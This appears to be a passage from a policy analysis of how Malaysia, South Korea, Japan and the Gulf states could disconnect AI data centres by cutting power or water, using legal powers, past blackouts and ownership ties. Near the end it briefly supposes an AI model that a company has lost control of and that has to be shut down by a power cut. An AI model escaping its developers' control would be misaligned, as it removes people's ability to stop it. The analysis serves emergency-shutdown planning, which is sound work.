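Disconnecting data centers in Peninsular Malaysia will need more care by the end of the decade. The government had approved 12.3 GW of supply for them by August 2026 and expects them to draw up to 8.39 GW in 2030, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). A draw of 8.39 GW would be roughly a third of the peninsula's peak demand. If Tenaga disconnected it in 17 steps of up to 500 MW, ten minutes apart, the process would take two hours and 40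 minutes.

Malaysian officials have several ways to refuse a new site. Tenaga has to agree to supply it. *Telekom Malaysia secures power supply for data centre in Johor* (Zakri, 2026) reports one such agreement, which provides 280 MW for an AI campus that Telekom Malaysia is building with a partner in Johor. Johor's committee checks each project's power and water demand and the limits of the local utilities, according to BTW Media's *Johor tightens power and water checks for data centres*. The state rejected about 30 percent of applications between June and October 2024.

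These controls favor AI. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that Malaysia had been limiting approvals for other data centers for one to two years while giving priority to AI projects, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. New data centers also must show they have their own power and water supplies before they connect, the research firm BMI notes in Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). If companies meet that condition with on-site power plants, a later grid cut will be less effective.

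Johor's limits on water may have the same effect. The state has stopped approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers, the industry's two most basic classes, because some use huge amounts of water, according to The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025). Tiers mainly describe how well a site copes with equipment failures, and higher-tier data centers have more than one power path and more backup equipment. The rule is meant to save water, but it also makes new sites harder to shut down by cutting their power.

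But cutting off water could also limit computing. AMRO estimates that a 100 MW data center with water-intensive cooling needs about 4.2 million liters a day, which would fill 120 road tankers of 35,000 liters. The same site would need about 17 tankers of diesel a day. If Johor's water company cut off the supply, the operator would have to reduce computing once its water tanks ran low, even with plenty of fuel. Water needs vary because some sites use treated wastewater or closed cooling systems. The 19 data centers operating in Johor have approval for a combined total of only 21.3 million liters a day, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026).

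Malaysia's legal position in an AI emergency is less clear than Singapore's. Tenaga's control room can disconnect customers to protect the grid, but a dangerous model would not necessarily threaten the grid. The federal government could go further if the king proclaimed an emergency under Article 150 of the constitution, which would let it issue ordinances with the force of law. The king did so in January 2021 because of COVID-19, but he had declined a proclamation more than two months earlier, so this route could be slow if the palace had doubts.

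### South Korea's network monopoly

KEPCO owns South Korea's transmission and distribution networks and sells electricity to nearly all customers, but a separate body, the Korea Power Exchange, runs the national control room. Most data centers are in and around Seoul, far from the big power stations on the coasts, and local opposition has delayed the lines that would connect them.

The government has therefore made it harder to connect large users. Since 2023, KEPCO has been able to refuse a new supply of 5 MW or more if it would endanger grid reliability. Since June 2024, a customer that wants 10 MW or more in a congested area has also had to pass a grid-impact review. The developer submits a study of the new load's effect on the network, and the energy ministry decides whether the project can go ahead, possibly with changes. The review also considers wider issues such as regional development.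 Lawmakers have proposed easing the review for AI data centers.

The review gives the ministry a technical file on each large new site before construction. But like the Irish rules, it doesn't include a general right to disconnect the site later, and data centers that connected before the review requirement took effect were exempt.

South Korea's quickest known cuts happened on 15 September 2011, when a late heat wave hit while many power stations were closed for maintenance. The power exchange ordered rotating blackouts shortly after 3 p.m., and KEPCO began disconnecting areas almost immediately, mostly without warning. Power was back before 8 p.m. The minister responsible for energy later resigned. The blackouts showed that a single network company could act within minutes, but KEPCO was cutting off whole areas to save the grid and didn't have to find particular customers.

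The government also has a slower legal route. The Energy Use Rationalization Act lets the minister restrict how and when people use energy, but, as elsewhere, only if supplies are seriously disrupted or likely to be. In August 2013 the government made the largest electricity users cut their peak demand by 3 to 15 percent.

KEPCO's monopoly may also weaken. SK and Amazon are building an AI data center of about 100 MW in Ulsan, near an SK company's gas-fired power plant. If the plant supplies it directly, opening KEPCO's breakers might not shut the data center down.

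### Japan's order of summer 2011

Japan has regional utilities, but its government still made thousands of large customers use less electricity after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The disaster closed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and many other power stations. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2011) expected the three eastern utilities to be 5.85 GW, or 7.3 percent, short of the previous summer's peak demand.

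The legal basis was Article 27 of the Electricity Business Act, which let the minister restrict electricity use to prevent a harmful shortage. Under the terms given in TEPCO's *Invocation of Article 27 of Electricity Business Act* (2011), customers with contracts for 500 kW or more had to keep their peak demand 15 percent below that of the same period a year earlier. In the Tokyo area, the limit applied from 9 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays from 1 July to 22 September. The government announced the limit on 25 May, 37 days before it took effect.

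The government exempted around 30 kinds of user it regarded as indispensable to the economy and society, or set them a smaller cut, according to Japan for Sustainability (2011). These users included data centers, hospitals, railways and banks' computer systems. Data centers still had to prepare. Tayama's *A Case of Project for Mandatory Curbs on Electricity Use* describes one company's project to cope with both a 15 percent cut and possible rolling blackouts.

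Customers cut demand on the first day to about 15 percent below the previous year's level in the Tokyo area and 22 percent below it in the northeast, according to newspaper figures in Power Magazine. The energy researcher Takahashi calculated that the Tokyo area's summer peak fell 18 percent, from 59.99 GW in July 2010 to 49.22 GW in August 2011. The two peak days were about equally hot.

That drop of almost 10.8 GW was nearly twice the shortage the government had predicted for the whole of eastern Japan. But it's impossible to attribute all of it to the order, because households and small businesses also saved power voluntarily and the disaster had damaged factories. On 30 August the ministry announced that it would relax the limits early, according to METI's *Restriction of electricity use based on article 27* (2011).

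Japan's government relied on customers to obey, so engineers didn't have to open breakers. Large users in the east could be fined if they refused, while the government only asked people in the west to save power, according to Energia.gr's *Japan Government Extends Power Saving To West Of Country* (2011). The maximum fine was 1 million yen, about $12,000 at the time, which an AI developer might pay rather than interrupt an important training run.

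Japan had also cut power at much shorter notice that spring. On the evening of 13 March, two days after the earthquake, TEPCO announced rolling blackouts for the next day. It divided its area into groups that would lose power for about three hours at a time. The blackouts disrupted hospitals and railways as well as factories. The government wanted the summer order partly to avoid repeating them, and it chose to give 37 days' notice so that companies could plan.

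Regional ownership of Japan's grid would do little to slow a cut aimed at AI today. Most Japanese data centers are around Tokyo and Osaka, so two network companies could disconnect most of them. A larger obstacle is that the legal power to restrict electricity use, now in Article 34-2, still requires a shortage. Even in 2011, it limited only the electricity a customer took from the utility, so a company could comply by running its own generators.

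### The Gulf campuses

The largest AI campus planned outside the United States is a 5 GW site in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati technology company G42 is building with American companies. OpenAI and Oracle will operate a 1 GW part called Stargate UAE, whose first 200 MW were due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, the AI company Humain announced first sites of up to 100 MW each in Riyadh and Dammam and wants 1.9 GW by 2030. It also plans a 500 MW data center for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Most of this capacity is only planned, and any Gulf site on Epoch AI's late November list was smaller than the 473 MW site in Johor.

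TRANSCO runs Abu Dhabi's high-voltage network, and another state company, EWEC, buys the electricity from the power plants. The developers expect the 5 GW campus to use nuclear, solar and gas power. EWEC and the renewable energy company Masdar are building 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries, intended to deliver 1 GW day and night. The project will help meet demand from AI, but it feeds the public grid, so if TRANSCO opened the campus's breakers, only a source at the campus, such as gas turbines, could keep it running.

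Saudi Electricity Company owns the Saudi transmission network. Most of the country's electricity comes from oil and gas, and the government is adding several gigawatts of gas and solar plants to meet general demand. DataVolt, a Saudi developer, plans a 1.5 GW AI campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea that would run on renewable energy. It isn't clear how much of that energy would come from plants connected directly to the campus.

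Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia publish technical codes that let the grid operator disconnect customers when frequency, voltage or supply is at risk. Much of what would matter in an AI emergency doesn't appear to be public, including the AI campuses' supply contracts, their place on any list of priority customers, the notice they would get before a cut, and the rules for cuts ordered for security reasons.

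The missing rules probably matter less than they would in Europe, because the rulers can change the law by decree and a local court would be unlikely to overrule them if a company sued. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs PIF, which owns most of Saudi Electricity and controls Humain, so he could tell Humain to shut down its computers without involving the grid. In the United Arab Emirates, the national security adviser is also G42's chairman. Officials who have staked so much money and prestige on AI might be very slow to order a shutdown, even if engineers could carry it out quickly.

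### Foreign computing on a host's grid

The electricity, building, chips and AI model at these sites may belong to companies from different countries. DayOne, which runs the large data center in Johor on Malaysian electricity, is based in Singapore and began as the international arm of China's GDS. Chinese technology companies rent space in Johor, and many of the chips there are American designs. If Malaysia cut off such a site, it could face complaints from Singapore, China and the United States.

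Contracts are probably the weakest restraint. A data center with a long-term supply agreement could claim damages for a wrongful disconnection, but it would normally be compensated later rather than reconnected right away. Similarly, American trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea let investors take a government to international arbitration, but this usually lasts years, and the agreements contain exceptions for security. The United States has no comparable agreement in force with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia.

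Control over chip exports gives the American government more influence. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At about 140 kW for a rack of 72, 35,000 chips would need a site of less than 100 MW. Both companies want far more chips, so they depend on further licenses, which the American government could withhold if a host country cut off power to an American company without a good reason. The Gulf states also rely on the United States for weapons and protection.

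American interests could just as easily favor a cut. If Washington thought a model at an American company's site abroad was dangerous, it would first tell the company to shut the model down, which the company could do remotely within minutes. If the company refused or had lost control of the model, Washington might ask the host country to cut the power. Singapore's minister could lawfully direct EMA for the sake of relations with another government, which seems to cover such a request. A Chinese company renting servers in Malaysia would be less likely to obey Washington, and Malaysia tries to stay on good terms with both China and the United States.

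Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would create "data embassies", data centers where a foreign country's law would apply to the data. This could stop Saudi officials from searching the servers or demanding files. The electricity would still come through Saudi substations, so a foreign government that wanted protection against a power cut would have to negotiate it separately.

A host country has many physical means of shutting down a data center, whatever it has promised. It controls the breakers, the roads to the site and usually the gas and water, and its police can enter the building. In March 2026, during Iran's attacks on the Gulf states, objects hit an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Amazon reported that the fire department had shut off power to both the facility and its generators. The firefighters did this to put out the fire, but a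 government would need to do the same to stop the computing in an AI emergency. Amazon's customers could still run their work in other countries, where the Emirati authorities could not cut the power.
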